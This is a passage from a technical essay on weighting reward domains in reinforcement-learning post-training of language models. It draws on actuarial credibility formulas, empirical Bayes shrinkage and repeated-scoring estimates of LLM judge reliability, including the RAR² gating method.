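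Nobody has tested the other rules this way, but their formulas suggest how they would behave. Under DISCO, noise can increase a group's weight. If a medical judge mistakenly passes one of 16 equally bad answers, the group gets a difficulty weight of 16.

DISCO's formula can reverse the update when scores are negative, as they can be in the ethics domain. Suppose two answers to a dilemma score −0.1 and −0.3. Their average is −0.2, so the difficulty weight is about −5 and the scaled rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, which would teach the model to prefer the worse answer. Zhou and colleagues designed the formula for rewards of 0 or 1, and they list noisy and continuous rewards as a question for further work.

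In the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, a domain whose judge gives nearly random verdicts would have high learnability, because those verdicts would produce large advantages. The resulting gradients should point in mostly unrelated directions, which would lower transferability, so the curriculum might avoid the domain. It would treat a domain with an accurate reward but a narrow skill the same way, because both would have a low cosine.

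OSOL's focus weights don't depend on the rewards. A mixture chosen by trial can reflect reward quality indirectly, because if the model learns nothing from a domain's reward, it should score badly on that domain in validation. This works only if the validation scores are more accurate than the training reward. If the same judge provides both, the developer will mistake the judge's consistent errors for progress.

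### How training on one domain changes the others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows the change in accuracy between the start and end of training, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
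| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did, but mathematics improved logic only a little. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the base model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning would bring out the skill. If so, the first column mainly reflects this model's pretraining, and another model might show a different pattern. Mathematics also improved science less than logic or puzzles did, which fits its low transferability in the curriculum experiments.

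The order of domains also matters when training runs in stages. The model scored 38.3% on science after training on science alone and 40.8% after training on mathematics and then science. When mathematics came second, its science score fell to 25.4%. For mathematics, science and logic in sequence, the best order averaged 70.0% and the worst 56.3%. Mixing all three from the start gave 71.9%.

Because of these effects, a domain's own improvement is an incomplete measure of what its weight is worth. Zhang, Wu and Lu trained Qwen3-4B on each of their three domains separately, and the changes from the base model were:

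| Trained on | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +8.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | +6.2 |
| Chat | −1.9 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +7.3 |
| Instruction following | −0.8 | −1.1 | +9.9 | +8.0 |

Ranking domains only by their own gains would put mathematics above chat. Including the effects on other domains would put chat above mathematics, if developers value a point in each domain equally. The margin is about one point, so repeating the experiment might change the order.

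Weights based on reliability would have the same problem, because a measure of a domain's own reward would miss the domain's effect on other domains. Training on a domain with a noisy judge may be worthwhile because it improves the model in other domains, while training on one with a perfect checker may make the model worse at others.

### Is the interference large enough to matter?

If domains hardly interfered with one another, a weighting rule could safely score each one alone. *To Mix or To Merge* provides the best evidence that interference is small. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers and then used GRPO in two ways. In the first, one model trained on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together. In the second, five specialists trained on one domain each, and a single student model then learned from all five.

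The jointly trained model averaged 61.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for the student, and used 58.3% as many GPU hours. It also beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of the nine benchmarks, and its largest deficit was 2.3 points, on code. It trained for 1,000 steps, while the specialists trained for 400 each, or 2,000 in all.

Other studies allow similar comparisons. In this table, "separately" means that each domain's score comes from a model trained only on that domain:

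| Source | Model | Domains | Separately | Together | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics, science, logic | 69.7 | 71.9 | +2.2 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned | Mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, tool use | 60.2 | 61.2 | +1.0 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics, science, puzzles | 47.1 | 47.7 | +0.6 |
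| Zhang, Wu and Lu | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, chat, instruction following | 48.5 | 46.4 | −2.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, code, science, tool use, safety | 55.5 | 52.7 | −2.9 |

The averages support calling the interference modest, since joint training never lowers them by more than three points and sometimes raises them. They fell in the two mixtures that include chat or safety, which is a reason for caution when adding ethical dilemmas to a mixture. But five comparisons with different amounts of training can't establish a pattern.

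Results for individual domains vary more than the averages. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the loss from joint training was 5.4 points on tool use and 4.9 on code, but only 0.2 on safety. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, joint training with plain GRPO lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's code score from 33.1 to 26.0, even though the training included code. Without a run on code alone, it's hard to tell how much of that drop came from the other domains.

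The largest losses in *When Domains Interact* came from training in stages. Mixing the domains avoided most of them, so they are weak evidence against a joint mixture. They are more relevant to methods that train on a single domain at each step, such as the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, although it switches domains far more often than staged training does.

A small average effect can also hide large effects that cancel out. For each prompt, Yu and colleagues separated the influence of the other prompts into the part that would lower its loss and the part that would raise it. Across their five domains, both parts were sizable but nearly cancelled out. Reducing a domain's weight would therefore weaken both its help and its harm to the other domains, and the balance could differ for each of them.

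Joint training may also harm abilities that nobody is measuring. *To Mix or To Merge* had each model check its own answers with the full reasoning in view. The fine-tuned model averaged 83.3 before reinforcement learning, the student that learned from the specialists averaged 81.0, and the jointly trained model averaged 58.1. On instruction following, the jointly trained model scored 27.5, down from 72.3. Its results on the nine benchmarks did not reveal that it had become worse at checking its own answers.

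## Credibility formulas and empirical Bayes shrinkage

The weighting rules that developers use today don't account for how accurate each domain's reward is. Insurers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1900s, because they often have to price insurance for a group whose own record is too short to rely on. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a small employer that wants dental insurance for its young male staff. Its records cover 8, 12 and 10 people in three successive years, with an average cost of $593 per person. A table built from much more data, but about other people, puts the cost at $700.

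Actuaries mix the two figures:

estimate = Z × (the group's own average) + (1 − Z) × (the average of all groups)

The credibility factor, Z, is a number from 0 to 1, and the complement is the figure that gets the remaining weight, 1 − Z. The difficulty is choosing Z. Venter writes in *Credibility* that classical statistics long used only directly relevant observations, while actuaries were already bringing in related data, sometimes in a fairly ad hoc way.

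### The square-root rule

The older method starts from the amount of data that would justify a Z of 1. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, derive it for the number of claims. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, the variance of their number equals its mean. A group with n₀ expected claims then has a standard deviation of √n₀, which is a fraction 1/√n₀ of the mean. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so a 90% chance of an error below 5% requires

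1.645/√n₀ = 0.05, or n₀ = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

A group with fewer claims gets partial trust:

Z = √(n/n₀)

With 270 claims, Z is about 0.50. Z uses a square root because the variance of an average is proportional to 1/n. Multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by n/n₀, so the group's contribution to the estimate has the same variance as it would with 1,082 claims.

The 5% margin of error and the 90% probability are matters of judgment. With a 10% margin, the standard falls to 271 claims, so the same 270 claims would get almost full trust. Actuaries raise the standard for noisier quantities. For the total cost of claims, the standard at a 5% margin rises to 5,410 if the standard deviation of a claim's size is twice the mean.

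But the rule doesn't account for how much the groups differ. If every group had the same true cost, the best estimate for each would be the overall average, however many claims it had. If the groups differed widely, a group's own few dozen claims might be a better guide than the overall average. Riis-Due, Landriault and Li point out in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches to the Problem of Actuarial Credibility* that the rule sets the weight solely from the number of data points. The rule limits how much a price can jump because of chance, and JuliaActuary's *Bayesian vs Limited Fluctuation Experience Analysis* notes that accuracy was never its purpose.

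### Bühlmann's formula

In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived a different Z by minimizing expected squared error. The derivation uses two variances. The within-variance, W, is the spread of a group's results around that group's true average, averaged over the groups. The between-variance, B, is the spread of the groups' true averages around the overall average.

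An average of n results has a sampling variance of W/n. If the estimate gives it weight Z, it contributes Z² × W/n to the squared error. The overall average misses a group's true value by B on average, in squared terms, and contributes (1 − Z)² × B. The random errors in a group's record are unrelated to where its true average lies, so there is no third term:

expected squared error = Z² × W/n + (1 − Z)² × B

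Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, observes that this is a parabola in the weight. Its lowest point is where the derivative is zero:

2Z × W/n − 2(1 − Z) × B = 0

Z = B / (B + W/n) = n / (n + k), with k = W/B

Noisy results increase k and lower Z, while large differences between groups do the opposite. Bühlmann assumed nothing about the shape of either distribution.

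Mahler and Dean describe a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.60 a year, in a population that averages 0.20. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the average within-variance is also 0.20. Suppose that the between-variance is 0.02, an invented figure. Then k is 10, and the best estimate for this driver is 0.33 × 0.60 + 0.67 × 0.20, or about 0.33 accidents a year. The table extends the example to longer records with the same average:

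| Years of record | Z | Estimate for this driver | Expected squared error, own record only | Expected squared error, population average only | Expected squared error, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

The errors are averages over all drivers. The mixture always does better than either source alone, and the benefit is greatest at ten years, when the two sources are equally accurate.

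We can read k as a number of imaginary observations. A k of 10 gives the same estimate as adding ten average years to the driver's record, which makes 3 actual accidents plus 2 from the added years, over 15 years, or 0.33 again. As n grows, Z approaches 1 but never reaches it. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, notes that once n is much larger than k, the gap between Z and 1 is roughly k/n, so halving it takes about twice as much data.

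The choice of formula can change a price noticeably. For the dental employer, *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* calculates a full-trust standard of 123 observations. With 30 observations, the square-root rule gives a Z of 0.49 and a price of $647. The chapter then assumes that the employer comes from a population of four kinds of group, with true averages from $400 to $800. These differences are large compared with the noise, so k is only 2.6, Z is 0.92 and the price is $602.

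Mahler compared the two rules and found that their curves have similar shapes. If the full-trust standard is about eight times k, with k expressed in claims, using the square-root rule instead of Bühlmann's raises the expected squared error by at most 12.5%. But a fixed standard can be far from eight times k. In the driver example, k is ten years, or two expected claims, so the matching standard would be about 16 claims. With the fixed standard of 1,082 claims, the driver's three accidents get a Z of only 0.05.

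Mahler also showed that k doesn't have to be exact. If it is wrong by a factor of two, Z changes by at most 0.17 and the expected squared error rises by at most 12.5%. For the driver with a five-year record, doubling k to 20 would lower Z from 0.33 to 0.20 and raise the error by 8%.

### Estimating the variances

Bühlmann left open how to find W and B, and remarked that nobody had yet tackled the problem. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, explains the standard estimates. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* has a small data set that shows how they work:

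| Group | Observations | Average | Sample variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14, 12, 10, 12 | 12 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 9, 16, 15, 12 | 13 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 7, 7 | 8 | 2.00 |

The estimate of W is the average of the three sample variances, 4.89. The variance of the group averages is 7, but this overstates B, because the averages would differ by chance even if the groups were identical. Subtracting the variance due to chance, W/n = 4.89/4 = 1.22, leaves an estimate of 5.78 for B. Then k is 0.85 and Z is 0.83, so the lowest group's estimate moves from 8 to about 8.5, toward the overall average of 11.

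Real groups rarely have equal amounts of data. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the formula in 1970 by assuming that the variance of an average falls in proportion to its exposure, which is a measure of how much was at risk, such as the number of insured vehicles. If group i has a total exposure of mᵢ, then

Zᵢ = mᵢ / (mᵢ + k)

All groups share one k but get different values of Z. The estimates of the two variances use the exposures as weights:

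W = Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ (Xᵢₜ − X̄ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (Nᵢ − 1)

B = [Σᵢ mᵢ (X̄ᵢ − X̄)² − (r − 1)W] / (m − Σᵢ mᵢ²/m)

Here Xᵢₜ is group i's result per unit of exposure in period t, mᵢₜ is its exposure in that period, and Nᵢ is its number of periods. X̄ᵢ is group i's average, X̄ is the overall average, r is the number of groups, and m is the total exposure.

Dean applies these formulas to two carpentry firms that insure their trucks. Firm A had 7 claims in 7 vehicle-years, and firm B had 3 claims in 9. The data give W = 0.37 and B = 0.18, so k is about 2.1, and Z is 0.77 for firm A and 0.81 for firm B. Shrinking each firm's rate toward the overall rate of 0.625 claims per vehicle-year gives estimates of 0.91 for firm A and 0.39 for firm B. Over the 16 vehicle-years, these estimates imply a total of 9.9 claims, slightly below the actual 10.

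*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter originally by Dean, closes this gap by using the average of the groups' results, weighted by their Z's, as the complement. The estimates then always add up to the actual total. For the two firms, that complement is 0.658.

### The same weight from empirical Bayes

Statisticians arrive at the same formula from a different model. Suppose that the true values of the groups follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance B, and that each group's observed average follows a normal distribution around its true value with sampling variance V. Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value for a group with average X̄ᵢ:

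μ + [B / (B + V)] × (X̄ᵢ − μ)

With V = W/n, the fraction in brackets is Bühlmann's Z. The method is Bayesian because it treats the true values as draws from a distribution, and empirical because it estimates that distribution's mean and variance from the same data. It is called shrinkage because the estimates end up closer together than the observed averages.

For most other distributions, Bühlmann's formula is only the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian answer. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* lists several other cases where it is exact. One of them is useful for pass-or-fail scores. If a group passes each test with a fixed probability, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b across groups, then the Bayesian estimate after x passes in n tests is

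(a + x) / (a + b + n)

This is Bühlmann's estimate with k = a + b.

### The James-Stein result

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a shrinkage result that doesn't require the groups to come from a common population. It applies to r ≥ 3 groups whose averages have independent normal errors with the same known variance V. They found shrunken estimates of the groups' true values whose expected total squared error is lower than that of the groups' own averages, whatever the true values are.

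If the estimates shrink toward a value fixed in advance, the weight on each group's own average is 1 − (r − 2)V/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances from that value. More often, they shrink toward the average of the groups themselves. Estimating that average uses up some of the information, so the method needs at least four groups:

Z = 1 − (r − 3)V/S, with S = Σᵢ (X̄ᵢ − X̄)²

This is close to the empirical Bayes weight. The variance of the observed averages, S/(r − 1), estimates B + V, so substituting it into the earlier formula gives Z = 1 − (r − 1)V/S. The only difference is r − 3 in place of r − 1. In 1983 the statistician Carl Morris presented the change as a correction that multiplies the shrinkage, 1 − Z, by (r − 3)/(r − 1). The correction is needed because S is in the denominator, so an S that is too small by chance increases the shrinkage more than an S that is too large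 by the same amount reduces it. Without the correction, the formula shrinks too much on average.

The correction matters most when there are few groups. The last column of this table assumes that B and V are equal, as they are after ten years in the driver example. Knowing B, V and the population mean exactly would then halve the total squared error:

| Groups | Correction to 1 − Z | Corrected Z if the uncorrected Z is 0.50 | Average reduction in total squared error |
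| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 47% |

The guarantee covers only the total error across groups. Shrinkage can reduce that total while making the estimate worse for a group whose true value is far from the others, as long as the other estimates improve by more. The total also counts errors in every group equally, regardless of their value weights, so a developer who cares most about one unusual domain has no guarantee that shrinkage will improve the estimate for that domain.

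### Five or ten groups

A developer may have only five or ten domains, which is too few to estimate the between-variance well. Suppose again that B and V are both 0.02, that all the distributions are normal and that W is known. The estimate of B is then within a factor of two of the true value only 36% of the time with five domains and 52% of the time with ten. Mahler's finding that a twofold error does little harm is therefore only partly reassuring.

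With so few groups, the choice of divisor also affects Z. In the three-group example, *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives a Z of 0.74 instead of 0.83. The lower figure follows from dividing the sum of the squared deviations of the group averages by 3, as maximum likelihood does, rather than by 2.

The estimate of B can also be negative, because it comes from a subtraction. Under the same assumptions, this happens 26% of the time with five groups and 12% with ten. Dean gives an example with two policyholders, one with 0, 3 and 0 claims in three years and the other with 2, 1 and 2. Their averages are 1 and 1.67, but their yearly results vary so much that the estimate of B is −0.33. Dean advises setting B to zero, which makes Z zero and gives both policyholders the same estimate. But *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* says the method can't be used in this case.

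A Z of zero means the data show no difference between the groups, but with so little data a real difference could easily go unnoticed. In another of Dean's examples, one policyholder has claims of 0, 0, 1 and 0, the other has 2, 1, 0 and 2, and Z is 0.71. Two fairly similar sets of claims can therefore produce a Z of zero or a fairly high one.

Dean notes that instead of estimating the variances, an actuary can choose k by judgment or use the value that would have best predicted past results. A third option is a fully Bayesian model, which starts with a prior distribution for B and so never produces a negative estimate, but the prior then strongly influences the answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used such a model to estimate crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars from 648 crashes in four US cities. With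 a common default prior, the predictions for a new city ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower prior. The resulting weights on the cities' own records were between 0.12 and 0.46.

More observations per group don't make up for having few groups. A developer who scores thousands of answers in each of five domains still has only five values from which to estimate how much domains differ. Treating prompts as the groups would supply many more values, but the estimate would then measure how much prompts differ, not domains.

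### What the formulas assume

The between-variance only makes sense if the groups are draws from one population. Otherwise the overall average may be a poor complement. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) gives an example from the records of 96 US commercial vehicle insurers. The overall average mostly reflected the large companies, and using it as the complement biased the estimates upward by about 6% for small companies and 26% for medium-sized ones. The same problem may arise when averaging across reward domains, since a mathematics checker and an ethics judge may have even less in common than a large and a small insurer.

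The formulas also assume that each group's average is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out in the long run. If a judge consistently overrates long answers, more scores will raise Z without making the average any more accurate.

Bühlmann's formula also assumes that a group's results are independent given its true average. If a judge misreads a criterion in the same way ten times, its ten verdicts contain less information than n = 10 implies. Riis-Due and colleagues trained reinforcement learning models to choose Z without this assumption. In tests where results were correlated between policyholders and over time, their models had 73% to 81% lower error than the square-root rule. They also report that their models outperformed Bühlmann's formula in other tests, so the formula's weights are not always the best available.

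The formula also depends on accurate variances. Dean notes that it is no longer strictly optimal once estimates replace the true values of W and B. Bühlmann-Straub also uses a single k for every group, which failed badly in Morris's data. Estimated separately, k was 577 for small companies, 9,163 for medium-sized ones and 51,360 for large ones, while the shared estimate was 17,547. A typical small company therefore got a Z of 0.16 instead of 0.85. Predictions for small companies stayed so close to the average that the actual differences between them were about four times as large as predicted.

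Finally, a group's true average must stay the same over time, which Bühlmann called homogeneity in time. Dean warns that this assumption often fails in practice, because young drivers improve with experience, businesses adopt safety measures and traffic gets heavier. In post-training, the same assumption would require a reward's quality to stay constant while the policy changes.

### Discounting old data

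If the true average drifts, older results reflect an average that has since changed. A simple remedy is to multiply the weight of each result by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every period of age. With λ = 0.6 and yearly periods, last year's result counts 60% as much as this year's, and the result from two years ago counts 36% as much. Actuaries often choose λ by judgment, but Morris estimated it together with Z and the complement in a single model.

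The estimates of λ were 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for medium-sized ones and 0.13 for large ones. Large companies' recent results were therefore the best guide to their next ones, while predictions for the others needed an average over several years. Morris trained the model on results up to 2005 and tested it on 2006 and 2007. Its prediction error was 25% lower than standard Bühlmann-Straub's (90% interval 7% to 42%), and its predictions for small companies were no longer too close together.

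That gain comes from several changes, since the model also lets Z and the complement vary with company size. Bühlmann-Straub with separate fixes for the same problems came within about 2.5% of the model's overall error, although adding the time weights made it less accurate for small companies. All the methods performed about equally well on a second line of insurance. The results support discounting where risks drift, but they don't show how much of the gain came from discounting.

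Discounting also throws away information. If results are independent and equally noisy, even an endless record with discount factor λ carries no more information than (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted periods. That limit is 11.5 periods for λ = 0.84, 4 for λ = 0.60 and 1.3 for λ = 0.13. If k is 10, Z cannot exceed 0.53, 0.29 or 0.12 respectively. This loss is reasonable only when the true average changes quickly.

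Sudden changes call for a different approach from gradually reducing the weight of old data. Jang treats each new version of a driverless car's software as a possible jump in risk and gives each version its own effect in the model.

### Grouping similar risks

When groups fall into recognizable classes, an actuary can shrink each group toward the average of its class, and each class toward the overall average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver with 0.60 accidents a year is young, that young drivers average 0.30 and that all drivers average 0.20. If the class has a Z of 0.8, the class estimate is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28. Drivers within a class differ less than drivers in general, so k for an individual rises, say from 10 to 15. Five years of records then give the driver a Z of 0.25 and an estimate of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.36, compared with 0.33 without the classes.

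This improves the complement, but it adds another between-variance to estimate and leaves fewer groups in each class. James-Stein shrinkage toward a class's own average requires at least four groups, so splitting five domains into classes of two and three would leave both classes too small.

Class membership can also be a matter of degree. Jang's model learns how similar cities are from their roads, population and past crashes, and its estimate for each city draws more on the cities that resemble it. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to individual car insurance policies. When its neural network makes a prediction, it looks up similar policies and weights each one by its similarity and exposure.

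In Jang's data, combining the cities' records clearly did better than treating each city separately. Four cities were too few to show that learned similarity improved on ordinary pooling, and Jang calculates that detecting the advantage would take about twelve.

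## Measuring how reliable a domain's reward is

A developer can estimate the two variances in a credibility formula for a reward by having the judge score the same answers more than once. Each answer corresponds to an insured driver, and each score to a year of that driver's records. An answer's true score is the average it would get if the judge scored it endlessly. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the variance between answers should include only differences in true scores within each prompt's group.

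Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that repeats when the judge scores the same answers again. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is therefore perfectly reliable. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for agreement with human raters, which is closer to validity.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts on one criterion, and let q be the probability that it passes a particular answer. The law of total variance splits the variance of a verdict v into two parts:

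Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) measures how much the answers really differ. The other term is the judge's noise, averaged over the answers. It is zero if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and largest if every verdict is a coin toss.

Say the judge passes 25% of answers overall. If it always passes a certain quarter of them and always fails the rest, Var(q) is 0.1875 and the noise is zero. If instead it passes every answer with probability 0.25, Var(q) is zero and the noise is 0.1875. With one verdict per answer, the two cases look identical however many answers are judged, because, as *RAR²* shows, the probability of any set of single verdicts depends only on the average pass rate. A second verdict on each answer distinguishes them, because the two verdicts always match in the first case and differ 37.5% of the time in the second.

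The table shows three criteria from a medical rubric, with invented verdicts. The judge scored four answers five times each on every criterion, and each criterion has 5 passes in 20 verdicts. The between-variance is the variance of the answers' averages minus a fifth of the within-variance, as in Bühlmann's method.

| Criterion | Passes out of five, by answer | Within-variance | Variance of the averages | Between-variance | Reliability of the averages |
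| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urges emergency care | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| Asks about medication | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.123 | 0.86 |
| Has a reassuring tone | 1, 2, 0, 2 | 0.200 | 0.037 | 0 (estimate −0.003) | 0 |

A single round of scoring could have returned 1, 0, 0 and 0 on all three criteria.

### How much scores vary between repeats

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each from 1 to 10. Rescoring noise made up 44.7% of the variance. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

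These figures probably overstate how reliable the same judges would be in training, because they include differences between questions, which GRPO removes. Suppose, as an invented example, that differences between questions contribute a variance of 0.040, differences between answers to the same question 0.005, and judge noise 0.010. Across the whole data set, 82% of the variance (0.045 out of 0.055) would recur if the judges scored the same answers again. Within a question, only 33% would (0.005 out of 0.015).

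Reliability also depends on the combination of judge and subject. When Yagubyan's judges chose the better of two answers to ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never departed from its majority choice, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 27% of the time. The test had too few ethics questions (two) to establish either judge's reliability on ethics, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge's reliability in one domain carries over to another.

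### How RAR² estimates reliability

*RAR²* applies repeated scoring during training, one criterion at a time. For each prompt, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample: the policy writes G = 16 answers.
2. Score: the judge gives K = 5 independent pass-or-fail verdicts on every criterion for every answer.
3. Count: for each criterion, the program records how many of the five verdicts each answer passed.
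4. Fit: it fits a Beta-Binomial model to those 16 counts.
5. Calculate: from the model, it works out the probability that real differences between answers make up at least half the variance of the five-verdict averages.
6. Gate: it keeps the criterion if that probability is at least 0.55, and otherwise drops it for all 16 answers.
7. Reward: it adds up the kept criteria at their original weights and divides by the sum of their positive weights. GRPO then computes the advantages as usual.

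The Beta-Binomial model treats the answers' pass probabilities as draws from a beta distribution. It has two unknowns for each criterion: the average pass probability μ, and φ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. If φ is 1, the judge always repeats itself. If φ is 0, knowing which answer the judge is scoring says nothing about the verdict. The two variances follow directly:

between-variance: B = μ(1 − μ)φ

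within-variance: W = μ(1 − μ)(1 − φ)

The reliability of an average of K verdicts is then

ρ = B / (B + W/K) = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

For K = 5, ρ is at least one half when φ is at least 1/6. This condition doesn't involve μ, so a criterion that catches a rare fault can still pass the gate, provided the judge catches the fault consistently.

The method is Bayesian, with a uniform prior on μ and a prior on φ that favors low values. Before any verdicts arrive, the probability that φ is at least 1/6 is (5/6)⁴, or 0.48. This is slightly below the threshold of 0.55, so a criterion needs some evidence of consistency to pass.

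The gate sometimes keeps criteria that would otherwise fail. It keeps every criterion if fewer than three answers have a complete set of verdicts when the time limit expires, or if dropping the failures would leave no positive weight. It also keeps any criterion whose counts provide too little evidence, and any that the developers have protected on normative grounds. When the developers test the finished model, they switch the gate off and score every criterion.

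### The same formula as Bühlmann's

*RAR²* calls its reliability formula the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more dependable a test becomes when they lengthen it. It goes back to a 1910 paper by Charles Spearman. Dividing the numerator and denominator by φ turns it into Bühlmann's credibility factor:

Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ) = K / (K + (1 − φ)/φ)

This is Z = n/(n + k), where n = K is the number of verdicts and k = (1 − φ)/φ. Dividing W by B gives the same k because μ(1 − μ) cancels. k also equals the sum of the beta distribution's two parameters, as in Bühlmann's estimate for pass-or-fail data.

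| φ | k | Z with 1 verdict | Z with 5 | Z with 7 | Z with 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.17 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Bühlmann's terms, the gate keeps a criterion if Z is probably at least one half, that is, if k is probably no larger than the number of verdicts. An actuary weights a group's data by Z, so a group with a Z of 0.4 still has some influence. But *RAR²* uses Z only to decide whether a criterion stays, and a criterion that stays keeps its full weight.

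### What the gate achieved

The tests used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and expert-written rubrics from the benchmarks HealthBench, PRBench (finance and law) and $OneMillion-Bench (five professional fields). The baseline averaged five verdicts per criterion and kept every criterion, so any difference from it comes from the gate, not the extra scoring.

The gate raised the average score over five test sets from 30.62 to 33.71 for the smaller model and from 43.85 to 47.51 for the larger one, gains of 3.09 and 3.66 points. *RAR²* also beat the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains on one class of criteria at a time, and it beat the strongest competitor, POW3R, by 1.61 and 1.90 points. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, but doesn't check whether the differences repeat.

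Further runs with the smaller model varied the gate. The averages here are over the same five test sets:

| Criteria kept in training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 30.62 |
| A random selection | 27.25 |
| Those whose estimated reliability is at least one half | 33.19 |
| Those that pass the Bayesian gate at 0.40 | 31.00 |
| Those that pass the Bayesian gate at 0.55 | 33.71 |
| Those that pass the Bayesian gate at 0.70 | 30.11 |

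Random removal dropped as many criteria as the gate did and made the model worse, so a shorter rubric does not explain the gain. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to random removal, because the criteria it dropped from each prompt were chosen before training. The model could never learn from those criteria on that prompt, whereas a criterion that fails the gate at one step can return later.

The moment-based gate in the third row estimates the two variances by subtraction, as in the table of medical criteria, and ignores the uncertainty in the estimates. It achieved 83% of the full method's gain. With 16 answers, the subtraction often gives a negative between-variance, which the gate treats as zero reliability. The Bayesian version handles those cases better, but a developer who pools thousands of answers would need it less.

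The threshold matters more than the choice of estimator. At 0.40, the gate removed fewer than 2% of criteria and helped little. At 0.70, it removed 12% to 26%, and the model did worse on every test set than it did without a gate. The threshold comparison and the main results use the same test questions, so the reported gains may slightly overstate the benefit of choosing 0.55.

*RAR²* classed more than 40% of HealthBench signals as unstable, but even the strict gate removed a far smaller share of criteria. The classification depends only on the within-variance, and a criterion with noisy verdicts can still pass the gate if the answers differ enough.

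Performance stopped improving at about five verdicts. Seven verdicts took 40% more judge calls than five and lowered the score in three of four settings, which fits the small differences between the columns for five and seven in the table of Z values. Training with the gate took 1.6% longer than the baseline on HealthBench and 2.9% longer on PRBench. These figures understate the added computation for a developer who now scores each answer once, because five verdicts need five times as many judge calls. The extra calls avoid slowing training only if the developer has enough hardware to run them in parallel. In these experiments, the judge ran on 16 dedicated GPUs, while the smaller policy trained on 8.

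The same judge model scored the training answers and the test answers, so part of the gain could reflect that model's scoring biases. A blind comparison by human experts makes this less likely. In 100 HealthBench pairs, the experts preferred the answer from the model trained with the gate 72 times and the baseline's answer 9 times. In 100 PRBench pairs, the counts were 79 and 18.

Another check against experts is harder to interpret. On PRBench, the share of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts that disagreed with the experts fell from 27.78% to 1.76% with the gate. But the gate dropped only about 15% of the verdicts, which can't by itself explain a 26-point fall, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

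### From criteria to a whole domain

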